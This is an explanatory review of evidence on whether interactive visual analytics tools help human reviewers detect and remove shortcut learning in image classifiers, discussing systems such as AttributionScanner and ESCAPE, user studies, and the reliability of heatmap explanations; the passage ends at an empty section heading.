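# Whether visual analytics steering interfaces help human reviewers catch shortcuts in learned models

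## What steering interfaces, shortcuts and over-trust are

A steering interface is an interactive display that lets a person inspect how a trained machine-learning model behaves and then change the model, its training data or its internal features. Many come from visual analytics, a field in which people analyse data by exploring computed results through interactive graphics. The person using the interface, called the reviewer, may be an engineer, a doctor or someone with no special training. One of the reviewer's jobs is to find shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it predicts the label (the right answer attached to each example) in the training data, though it has no real connection to the task. It is unclear whether reviewers who use these interfaces find and remove shortcuts or only come to feel that they have.

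Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on examples they held back from training. Those examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how an image model's score stays high throughout development but can drop sharply once the model meets data from another source. This has led to interest in having people look inside models. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for this oversight and warn that bad design creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

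### How a test score hides a shortcut

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 chest scans, half of them from patients with a disease. Some scans have a small hospital tag in the corner, and because of paperwork, the tag appears mostly on the scans of sick patients.

| | Tag | No tag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 | 500 |

A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that uses only the tag, labeling every tagged scan "diseased" and every other scan "healthy", gets 450 + 475 = 925 scans right, an accuracy of 92.5%. It mislabels all 50 untagged diseased scans and all 25 tagged healthy scans. It would score about the same on a new test set from the same hospital. A second model that uses the lungs instead of the tag, and is right on 88% of scans of every kind, would score 4.5 points lower on the hospital's test. But only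 the second model would be useful at a clinic that doesn't tag its scans, because the tag classifier would label every patient there healthy.

Real cases are similar. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study how well pneumonia classifiers carry over from one hospital system to another. Delzer and Bender cite that work among their medical examples of shortcuts, which include a pneumonia model whose predictions rested on hospital-specific markers. Another well-known case involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) recounts an older result in which a classifier scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The score is the chance that the model ranks a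 random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Patients without drains include the untreated ones who most need a diagnosis.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Under this definition, spurious correlations are in the data and shortcuts are in the model's behavior, although many writers use the two terms for the same thing. The difference matters to a reviewer because the data may contain a suspicious pattern that the model under review ignores.

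Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a bird classifier can label many images correctly from the background alone. Others come from how the data was collected, as with the hospital tag. Models readily learn both kinds because training rewards correct labels without specifying how to reach them, and a crisp tag is easier to learn than a faint shadow on a lung. The data can't determine which features are relevant, because that depends on the task. A habitat classifier, for example, should use the water and ignore the bird. Someone who knows the model's purpose has to decide which features it should use, and that is probably the best argument for putting a person in the loop.

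### What a reviewer sees

An explanation is any displayed account of why a model gave an output. The main kinds differ a good deal in what they could reveal about the tag.

- Attribution scores how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to the output. Drawn over an image it becomes a heatmap. *RoentMod*, a paper on modifying chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, describes the usual calculation: the score for a pixel is how much the prediction would change if the pixel changed. A heatmap for the tag classifier would glow in the corner.
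- Concept scores measure how sensitive the model is to something a person has named, such as "text in the corner". Somebody has to think of the concept first.
- Influential training examples are the items in the training data that did most to produce a given prediction. For a tagged scan, they would mostly be other tagged scans.
- Internal features are patterns of activity inside the model. A common way to extract them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the display for each feature is a row of the five X-rays on which it is most active, with the active patches highlighted, and the job is to spot features that track the chest drain. The auditors there are AI agents, though the same display would serve a person.
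- Written reasoning is the text a language model produces on the way to its answer. It is the easiest kind to read, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer.

Some interfaces also show a counterfactual, a minimally altered input that changes the model's decision. If erasing the tag changes the decision from "diseased" to "healthy", the reviewer learns that the decision depended on the tag. This is stronger evidence than a bright patch on a heatmap.

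### The five steps of steering

The standard definition of visual analytics, repeated in *VILOD* (2025), is "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". In machine learning, its usual goals are to understand, diagnose and refine models. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) uses these three goals to frame its survey of 143 papers. Steering is the part that changes the model. *BEAMES* (Das, Cashman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as repeatedly changing a model's parameters to produce updated results. Users of the BEAMES system do this by moving sliders that give more or less weight to particular rows and columns of a data table.

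A round of steering has five steps, and any of them can fail. The interface displays evidence about the model, and the reviewer judges whether the model is using a sensible basis for its outputs. If it isn't, the reviewer enters a correction, the system updates the model, and someone checks whether the shortcut is gone.

The display can fail because the shortcut itself is invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks exploit subtle imaging cues that are not obvious to humans, and that a patient's age, sex or race can act as an unintended predictor in several types of medical image. Reviewers can find little to object to in a heatmap spread thinly over the whole image. The display can also highlight the wrong feature. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heatmaps rarely separate the features that drive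 a prediction from those that merely accompany it.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an image model with 144 attention heads, components that weight some parts of an image more than others. One head favoured the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, over the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched this head off in a model fine-tuned for X-ray diagnosis, only 5.0% of predictions changed, and changes were no more common on the images where the head had favoured the corner (4.9%) than on the rest (5.2%). Switching off three such heads had no specific effect either. They conclude that the model stores the corner text redundantly, in more places than they found. But the results fit just as well with the diagnosis never having depended much on the text. The head already behaved this way in a model trained on general photographs,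 before any training on X-rays, so it may respond to any high-contrast corner. A reviewer who saw only the attention map could not have told whether the diagnosis depended on the text.

The human reviewer has to judge the evidence. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the evidence be available and that the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer may notice a highlighted corner of the image, for example, but mistakenly decide that the model is picking up the edge of the lung.

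A reviewer who judges a model correctly still needs a way to act on that judgment. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) coded 184 papers on visual analytics for machine learning, all from the field's main conference between 2016 and 2025. In 60.3% of the papers, users took concrete actions inside the system. Another 12.5% reported actions taken elsewhere, such as in code, and the remaining 27.2% reported no action or only an imagined one. Xing and colleagues call this "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics, which seems too strong, because a report that a user changed a setting shows that the change was possible but not whether the model improved or lost a shortcut.

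Machine learning has its own approach to the correction and the update, called explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects the model's explanations and the corrections feed into training. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) divides the loop into four modules: select an example, explain the prediction, obtain the person's feedback, and revise the model. In the version from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), the program shows the user an example with its prediction and explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have counted. The program then makes copies of the example with the marked parts randomised or replaced, keeps the label, and retrains on the enlarged data. For a tagged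 scan of a sick patient, it would add several copies with a scrambled tag, all labelled "diseased".

This update acts on the part the user marked. If the tagged scans also came from a machine with distinctive contrast, the model might rely on that contrast next. Other correction methods take more preparation because they require labels showing, for at least some examples, whether the suspect feature is present. Delzer and Bender point out that such labels are rarely available.

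The four-module loop has no separate step for checking. In practice, reviewers rely on the next round of explanations, which is risky if the explanations were unreliable in the first place. A better check uses cases where the shortcut and the truth disagree, but only 75 of the 1,000 invented scans qualify. A random tenth of the data, set aside for checking, would contain about five untagged diseased scans and two or three tagged healthy ones. One lucky guess among the five would change the accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found in their experiments that having so few informative examples made choosing between corrected models unreliable. Overall accuracy can even be misleading, as the 88% lung model showed.

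### Trust and reliance

Trust is a reviewer's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how the reviewer acts on the system's output, by accepting or rejecting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may have to use a system they distrust, or may often overrule one they like. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so this literature is less informative about radiologists or engineers.

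Over-trust is more trust than the system's performance warrants. It becomes over-reliance when reviewers act on it by accepting wrong outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also treats over-reliance as an action rather than a feeling. The opposite attitude is under-trust, and the opposite behaviour, rejecting correct outputs, is under-reliance. An interface that makes reviewers suspicious of everything replaces over-trust with under-trust.

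A shortcut can lead an analyst to over-trust a model by creating uncertainty the analyst does not notice. *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty* (Boley and Sun, 2022) discusses a theory that an analyst's trust is high both when there is little uncertainty and the analyst knows it, and when there is uncertainty the analyst has not noticed. The two situations would feel the same to the analyst. The paper is a theoretical survey and does not test this claim, but the tag classifier fits it well. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 of its outputs would be right 925 times, so an experiment that scored reliance on each output separately would find little over-reliance.

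It makes more sense to score reviewers on whole models. The hit rate is the share of faulty models that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models that the reviewer flags. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people watching for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Neither rate means much alone. In another invented example, two reviewers each inspect ten models with shortcuts and ten without. Ann flags nine of the faulty models and six of the sound ones, while Ben flags seven faulty models and one sound one. Ann has the higher hit rate, 90% against 70%, largely because she flags 15 of the 20 models and Ben flags only eight.

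The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds of model apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. The measure of ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Ann scores 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and Ben scores 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80. An interface that made reviewers like Ben perform like Ann would raise the hit rate but make them worse at telling the models apart.

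A hit can also be accidental, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects an error and names the criterion that the error violated. Human studies need the same care, because people often treat three different achievements as one. The first is noticing a wrong output, as when a doctor overrules the classifier on one of the 50 untagged sick patients. This protects the patient but doesn't change the model. The second is noticing a wrong reason behind a right output, as when a reviewer sees that a correct diagnosis rests on the tag. The third is removing the wrong reason, as when a reviewer's correction leaves a model that no longer responds to the tag.

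Catching a shortcut means noticing that the model relies on the wrong reason and removing that reliance. Either can happen without the other. A reviewer may spot the tag but enter a correction that has no effect on the model, or a team may add scans from ten more hospitals and break the link between tag and disease before anyone has noticed it. A better model at the end of a steering session is therefore weak evidence that the interface helped, unless the experiment can show that the reviewer's correction caused the improvement.

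## How interfaces bring a suspicious pattern to a reviewer's attention

A heatmap explains only one prediction. If it highlights the tag in the corner of one scan, a developer can't tell whether the model always uses the tag or did so only once, and checking a heatmap for every image in a large dataset is impractical. Interfaces designed to expose shortcuts therefore group images so that a reviewer can examine a whole group at once.

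Slice finding is one way to form the groups. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a property and on which the model behaves in a common way. Slice-finding tools usually search for slices where the model performs badly, so they can miss shortcuts. In the invented hospital example, the tag classifier is right on 450 of the 475 tagged scans (94.7%) and on 475 of the 525 untagged scans (90.5%). In a list sorted by accuracy, the tagged scans would rank above the untagged ones. The untagged slice contains all the missed patients, which would hint to a reviewer that something is wrong, but nothing in those images points to the tag.

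The tool also has to identify which scans have tags. Many methods rely on metadata, the descriptions people have attached to each image, which is expensive to collect. Others use a vision-language model to write the descriptions. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024) warn in *AttributionScanner* that such models make mistakes in specialised domains, and they built a system that forms slices using only the images and the trained model.

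### Grouping images by what the model attends to

AttributionScanner takes a set of images and a trained convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier. For each image it runs Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method. It then averages the network's internal description of the regions, using the heatmap's scores as weights:

weighted average = sum over all regions of (weight of region × features of region), where the weights add up to 1.

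If 90% of the weight falls on the hospital tag, 90% of the average comes from the tag. Two scans of very different lungs will have nearly the same average, provided the model attended to the tag in both.

The system then places all the images on a flat map, putting those with similar averages close together, and divides the map into slices with a standard clustering method. It increases the number of slices until the images within each are similar enough. This produced 50 slices for one dataset and 46 for another.

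The reviewer sees a mosaic in which each tile shows a synthetic picture representing one slice. The system makes the picture by adjusting pixels until the model's response roughly matches its average response to the slice. If the model attends to gray hair in a slice, the tile should look something like gray hair. A table next to the mosaic lists each slice's accuracy and confidence, and selecting a slice opens the original images with their heatmaps.

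The reviewer can then double-click a tile and label it "core" if the model is using a sensible feature, or "spurious" if it isn't. After a single label, the system estimates how likely every other slice is to be spurious, assuming that slices close together on the map should get the same label. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail for models with many unrelated classes, since a slice of huskies and a slice of penguins may be far apart even when the model handles both properly. A mistaken first label could also lead the reviewer to look in the wrong places.

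One of the two models tested with the system sorted 202,599 celebrity photographs by whether the person had gray hair, with 98.0% accuracy. Reviewers found several slices on which the model was always right but the heatmaps highlighted the mouth or eyes. In another slice, with 72.4% accuracy, the heatmaps highlighted the background. Reviewers also found photographs with wrong labels. Nobody had planted these patterns, and a search for poorly performing slices would have missed the ones with perfect accuracy.

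It's less clear that the model depended on mouths. When Xuan and colleagues added noise to the regions they counted as spurious, the original model's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.2%. Noise on the core regions lowered it to 97.6%. Neither drop suggests heavy reliance on either kind of region, although an average over the whole test set could hide a large effect in a few slices.

The other model classified birds in Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The reviewers knew that the model probably used the background, but worked as if they didn't. They found slices in which the heatmaps covered water or land. They also noticed that the model used the bird in a slice where the birds looked very similar, and used the background in a slice where the birds varied but the backgrounds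 were nearly the same. This pattern may explain when the model relies on the shortcut, and an accuracy score alone would not have suggested it.

After retraining with noise over the suspect regions, the bird model's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. Noise over the core regions also lowered the model's accuracy more than before, to 77.9% compared with 82.8% for the original model, which suggests that the retrained model relied more on the birds. Xuan and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for waterbirds on land, which would have been the most direct test.

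### Tying a named concept to a class

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) opens with a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted classes, and highlights the errors that the model made with high confidence. The reviewer picks two classes, such as cats and dogs, and the interface plots their images as dots on a map. Selecting a region of the map fills four panels: cats classified as cats, cats classified as dogs, dogs classified as dogs, and dogs classified as cats. If the misclassified cats are mostly on grass, and so are the correctly classified dogs, the reviewer has reason to suspect that the model is using grass to identify dogs.

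This contrast would work well for the hospital's tag classifier, because all 25 healthy scans that the model misclassifies as diseased have a tag, and none of the 475 healthy scans that it classifies correctly has one. But the method needs errors. If the hospital had tagged every sick patient and no healthy one, the model would make no mistakes on the hospital's own test set, and the two panels for errors would be empty.

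To test a suspicion, the reviewer has the system cut the images into segments, picks out patches of grass and saves them as a concept. ESCAPE represents each image and each segment as a vector, a list of numbers taken from one of the network's later layers. The concept vector c is the average of its segments' vectors. The basic association between an image x and the concept is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

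association(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the vector for grass is (3, 4). A photograph of a dog on a lawn, at (4, 3), has a cosine similarity to grass of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A photograph of a cat on a sofa, at (4, −3), has a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. In practice, the vectors for whole images and small segments occupy different parts of the network's internal space, so ESCAPE first rescales both using the mean and standard deviation of the image vectors.

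It then ranks the images in two ways. The absolute ranking orders them by their association with grass. The exclusive ranking covers only the images for which grass is the strongest of the concepts defined so far, after standardising the scores within each image. If A and E are an image's positions in these rankings, as fractions with 1 at the top, the combined score is:

combined(x, c) = 1 / (0.2/E + 0.8/A)

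If the dog on the lawn has A = 0.9 and E = 0.6, its combined score is 1 / (0.33 + 0.89) = 0.82. With E = 0.1, the score would drop to 0.35, because a low position in either ranking lowers it sharply. The exclusive ranking also depends on which concepts the reviewer has defined. If nobody has created a "person" concept, a photograph of a dog and its owner in a park may count as a grass picture.

Finally, ESCAPE compares the classes:

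disparity(c) = sum of combined scores over dogs − sum of combined scores over cats

The scores of three dogs (0.82, 0.70 and 0.48) add up to 2.00, and those of three cats (0.35, 0.15 and 0.10) add up to 0.60. The disparity is +1.40, so grass leans towards dogs. One weakness is that the formula uses sums rather than averages. Six dogs with the same mix of scores would raise the disparity to +3.40, even though no dog would be more strongly associated with grass.

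The disparity describes the training images as the network represents them. It doesn't establish that grass affects the predictions, so ESCAPE also calculates how sensitive the model's wrong predictions are to a small shift in the direction of the concept vector. A scatterplot shows each concept's disparity on the horizontal axis and its influence on errors on the vertical axis. This design is sensible because it separates a correlation in the data from a shortcut in the model. A concept far to the left or right and close to the horizontal midline is strongly tied to a class but has little to do with the mistakes.

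The name a reviewer gives a concept can still mislead. When Ahn and colleagues interviewed two experts in predictive modelling as they used the system, one examined the concept "cage". The images most strongly associated with it included tiles, leashes, walls and rugs, which mostly share a striped or grid-like pattern, so the network had apparently learned something closer to "grid". The expert could see this because the interface lists the top images for each concept, but someone who looked only at the scatterplot would have drawn a conclusion about cages.

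ESCAPE can also subtract a concept from selected training images by removing the part of each image's vector that points in the concept's direction. The vector for the dog on the lawn would change from (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to grass and so has an association of zero. In a cats-and-dogs model, removing grass from 200 images halved the disparity and raised accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. The same operation on 200 random images lowered accuracy to 91.5%.

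With DASH, a system that Kwon, Lee and colleagues published in 2022, the reviewer looks for an irrelevant visual factor and names it, and an image generator then produces new training images that break the factor's link with the class. For cats and dogs, these might be cats on grass. In the hospital example, it would take 425 new tagged healthy scans and 425 new untagged diseased ones to make the tag uninformative, because half of the 900 tagged scans and half of the 950 untagged ones would then be diseased. The reviewer has to recognise the factor first, so the generator can't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed. A network that learned to tell generated scans from real ones could also go on using the tag, by treating it as a sign of disease in real scans and of health in generated ones.

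### What people found when they used them

Ten machine-learning experts tried AttributionScanner. None had worked on the project or seen the system before, and six had more than five years of experience. They thought aloud as they explored the two models and then filled in a questionnaire. Eight strongly agreed that the system helps validate models, and all ten expressed strong confidence in what they had learned from it.

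The study had no comparison tool, and Xuan and colleagues attribute the findings to "ML experts" as a group without counting how many people noticed each problem, so anywhere from one to all ten may have spotted the backgrounds. Without a count of correct findings, strong confidence could mean either that the system worked well or that it only made people feel they understood the model.

The trial of ESCAPE is more informative because Ahn and colleagues knew what there was to find. They started with 2,600 photographs of cats and dogs and strengthened five associations by removing training images that contradicted them. They recruited 22 students with experience in machine learning or statistics, 13 of them doctoral students. Eleven used ESCAPE, and the other 11 used a simple alternative with a confusion matrix and a list of images with their true class, predicted class and confidence. Each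 session lasted an hour, including a 15-minute introduction. The table shows how many people in each group identified each association when they had no ready-made concepts to choose from.

| Strengthened association | ESCAPE (11 people) | Simple tool (11 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cage with cats | 8 | 2 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 | 1 |
| Person with dogs | 6 | 4 |
| Red or pink object with cats | 1 | 0 |
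| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 | 1 |

ESCAPE users made 22 of 55 possible finds, an average of two of the five associations each. The others made eight, or about 0.7 each. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.03 for cages and 0.02 for grass, so those differences are unlikely to be luck. The difference for people in the picture could easily be chance (p = 0.67). Because the groups are so small, even the best result, eight out of 11, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%.

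This is decent evidence that the interface helped, at least with objects that are easy to recognise and name. Colours went almost unnoticed in both groups. Ahn and colleagues suggest this is because colours were the least biased of the five associations and less noticeable in the test images. That seems reasonable, but it also means the trial can't show whether people miss colours in general or only weak patterns. The simple tool was also a fairly weak comparison. Eight of its 11 users compared different kinds of error unprompted, which the four panels of ESCAPE make much easier. A tool with only those panels might have done nearly as well as the full system.

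ESCAPE users found only 40% of the associations and had no way of knowing which ones they had missed. They still gave it an average of 4.91 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.80 for the simple tool.

False alarms are harder to judge, because everyone in this trial reviewed a model with shortcuts and was asked to look for them. Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 0.75, meaning that about three in four of the concepts people named were right, and a recall of 0.39, meaning that people found about two-fifths of what was there. Recall is a hit rate for associations, but precision is not the false alarm rate defined earlier, which can only be measured on sound models. Participants also relied on common sense, for example that cats live indoors and are likely to be in a cage. Someone who suspected cages for that reason would have scored a hit here and might also have suspected them in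 a model that ignored them. Both groups could use common sense, so it can't easily explain ESCAPE's advantage, but it makes the hit rate hard to apply to less familiar images such as X-rays.

In *VISPUR*, Teng, Ahn and Lin (2023) ran another controlled study, but on misleading associations in data and without a trained model. They focused on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when the data is split into groups. In their example, people who took a job-training programme earned less than people who didn't, yet among both Black and non-Black people, those who took it earned more. The VISPUR interface suggests variables that might be distorting a comparison and shows the subgroups side by side.

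Twenty-one people with a basic knowledge of statistics each used both VISPUR and a plain table with bar charts to answer questions about simulated datasets of 1,500 records. They were right 85% of the time with VISPUR and 70% with the table, and their average certainty was 72.3% with VISPUR and 53.0% with the table. Certainty rose significantly on all four groups of questions, but accuracy rose significantly on only three. The exception was the group that asked people to interpret the misleading association. VISPUR may have made people over-confident on those questions, but a sample of 21 could also have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

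Some participants also overlooked the display when it conflicted with what they already believed. One reasoned that "taking a training program shouldn't be bad" and recommended it every time. A reviewer who is sure that a model uses the lungs might likewise overlook a highlighted corner of the image.

### What the published case studies can establish

Few studies in this field count correct answers. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, closely read 52 papers on visualization for machine learning. They chose papers that presented an interactive tool, described how people would use it to change part of a machine-learning system, and included some evaluation. All 52 used case studies, but only eight measured how well users performed.

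In 27 of the 52 papers reviewed, someone acted on an insight gained from a tool, for example by relabelling data or changing the network's design. An expert user did so in 15 of these papers; in the other 12, only the authors did, in demonstrations they had designed. Nineteen papers described or measured the effect of an action on the model or the process for building it. The other 33 gave no concrete evidence that using the tool had improved anything, although many had claimed that it would.

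The experts were also not always independent. In three papers, authors were among the experts consulted during the tool's design. Subramonyam and Hullman found multiple papers in which the same few people helped design a system and then evaluated it. In others, it was unclear whether authors took part in the case studies. People who have spent months shaping a tool know where to look, so their success is weak evidence that a newcomer would succeed.

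Papers with a concrete action, whether inside or outside the system, make up 72.8% of the 2026 survey by Xing and colleagues, compared with 52% (27 of 52) of the 2023 survey. These percentages are not directly comparable because the two surveys selected papers differently. Xing and colleagues also did not record who took the action or whether the model improved, so there are no newer figures to compare with the earlier counts of 15 papers with an action by an expert and 19 with a described effect.

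Xing and colleagues estimate that at least 65% of the 2022–25 papers in their collection described actions inside the system, up from a "moderate" share in 2016–18. They also say that papers with no action, or only an imagined one, are in decline. But they put the share of such papers at about 27% "even in recent years", the same as for the whole decade, so any change is probably modest.

Some of the growth also comes from systems in which the user edits a prompt, the written instruction to a language model, to get a new output. This counts as an action, but it doesn't change the model. In papers about developing models, the most common action was adjusting training settings (39 of 118 workflows), which may not affect a shortcut. Only 20 involved editing data.

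Subramonyam and Hullman compare case studies to existence proofs in mathematics, which show that something exists but not how common it is. When a reviewer uses AttributionScanner to find a slice of perfectly classified faces with the heatmap on the mouth, the case study shows that the tool can bring such a pattern to a reviewer's attention. This is a reasonable first thing to establish for a new kind of display.

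A case study can't provide a success rate, because readers don't know how many attempts the team made. Suppose two teams each test an interface on 20 models with shortcuts, and one team finds the shortcut in 18 models while the other finds it in three. If each publishes its three best examples, the two papers will look about equally impressive. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally did not explain how they had chosen their examples. They mention one exception, which reported that the team had explored many possible uses before settling on the ones it presented.

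Familiar datasets make the problem worse. Designers who already know that a bird classifier uses the background can adjust a display until the background stands out, then present the result as a demonstration. The same display may reveal much less about a different shortcut. This concern applies to the Waterbirds study, and less to the gray-hair model, where nobody had planted the patterns. But the gray-hair model had no list of true shortcuts to check the reviewers' findings against, so a mistaken finding could have been accepted as correct.

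Case studies provide even less information about false alarms. If the model under review is known to have a shortcut, a reviewer who distrusts every model will appear to have detected it. Ann, who flagged six of ten sound models in the earlier example, would do well in such a study. A study could distinguish her from Ben only if it included sound models and reported what the reviewers said about them, which neither the AttributionScanner study nor the ESCAPE trial did.

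## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut the reviewer does not already suspect

Everyone in the ESCAPE trial was looking for shortcuts, but a developer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know whether it has one, let alone which. Not knowing makes review harder, because the reviewer usually has to choose which image or concept to examine. A reviewer who suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag can open a tagged scan and check its heatmap. A reviewer who doesn't may look only at the lungs, or happen to open scans that have no tag.

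Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they do not already suspect, and found that they mostly do not. The tests covered heatmaps, concept scores and influential training examples, all of which are post hoc, meaning that a program computes them from a finished model. The experiments hold up fairly well, although some of the numbers support the conclusion less than the paper suggests.

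### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers for three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: an "MGH" tag like a hospital's stamp, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background, which people are much less likely to notice. In the bone-age task, that class was pre-puberty, one of five age groups.

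A model trained on these images might still ignore the signal, so they measured its reliance with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had put in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the linked class:

spurious score = images that switch to the linked class / images tested

If a bone-age model puts 200 untagged X-rays in the four groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding a tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 180 / 200 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The hypothetical tag classifier from the hospital example would score 1.0, because it labels every tagged scan "diseased".

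This score depends only on the model's behaviour, so it is a fair standard for judging explanations. But the cut-offs exclude the models in between, such as one that switched its prediction on 40% of images, which would still worry a hospital. Partial reliance on a shortcut is presumably harder to spot than near-total reliance, so the experiment tested the explanations on fairly easy cases.

### Comparing heatmaps from faulty and sound models

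Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures for heatmaps, each using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is usually far below 0.1 for two random ones. The table gives the results for plain gradients, the simplest heatmap method, on the tag in the bone-age task.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Similarity | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-signal detection | Faulty model on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | High |
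| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal models on the same untagged X-ray | 0.37 | Low |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal models on the same tagged X-ray | 0.51 | Low |

The first result is encouraging. If a reviewer knows to open a tagged X-ray, the faulty model's heatmap points mostly at the tag.

The second measure simulates a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged X-rays. If the faulty model's heatmaps look just like a normal model's, nothing will alert the reviewer. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do fail in this way for the tag and the stripes. But on their scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The similarity here was 0.37, so the two models' heatmaps differed considerably. Two of the other three heatmap methods gave similar results (0.39 and 0.35). Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, produced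 heatmaps that looked much alike.

The conclusion is probably still right, because a reviewer normally has only one model to look at. Bright spots scattered over the finger joints seem unremarkable without a sound model's heatmap for comparison. Even a second model might not help much, because two sound models that start training from different random settings can also produce different heatmaps. A developer would need to know how much those heatmaps usually differ before interpreting the 0.37.

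Even knowing that the shortcut was a blur didn't help detect it. Plain gradients scored only 0.21 on known-signal detection in the bone-age task, and no method scored above 0.35 on any task. The measure may partly explain these low scores, since an ideal map for the blur would have to cover the whole background. But a reviewer would face the same difficulty, because a faint glow around a hand doesn't look like evidence of anything.

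### A bright tag on a sound model

The false alarm figure of 0.51 means that a normal model's heatmap also changes when a tag appears, even though the tag has almost no effect on its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal model's heatmap with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.56, not far below the faulty model's 0.65. In the dog-breed task, the normal model scored higher than the faulty one, at 0.76 versus 0.71. A reviewer who took a bright tag as proof of a shortcut would have flagged both models.

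More recent work suggests that this problem is worse than the 2022 figures imply. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the first set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures were partly covered by a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful shortcut. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their score, on the same scale as the chest-drain result, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal.

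They then applied five heatmap methods to all the networks and divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, regardless of how the network had been trained. Among networks that had seen watermarks in training, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark was a shortcut explained 2% or 3%. The ratio for watermarked pictures was highest in networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

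Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mostly highlight whatever stands out in a picture. This fits their data well, but they ignored whether each pixel pushed the network towards "cat" or "dog", and that direction might have helped identify the shortcut. The ratio was slightly but consistently higher when the watermark was a shortcut. A person looking at a few heatmaps almost certainly couldn't use such a small difference, though a program that averaged over thousands of pictures might be able to.

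Once a reviewer suspects that the model relies on the tag, pasting the tag onto untagged images and checking whether the predictions change is a better test than any heatmap. Heatmaps would be most useful for raising that suspicion. They can do so if the reviewer opens the right image, but they will also raise many false suspicions.

### Concept scores and training examples

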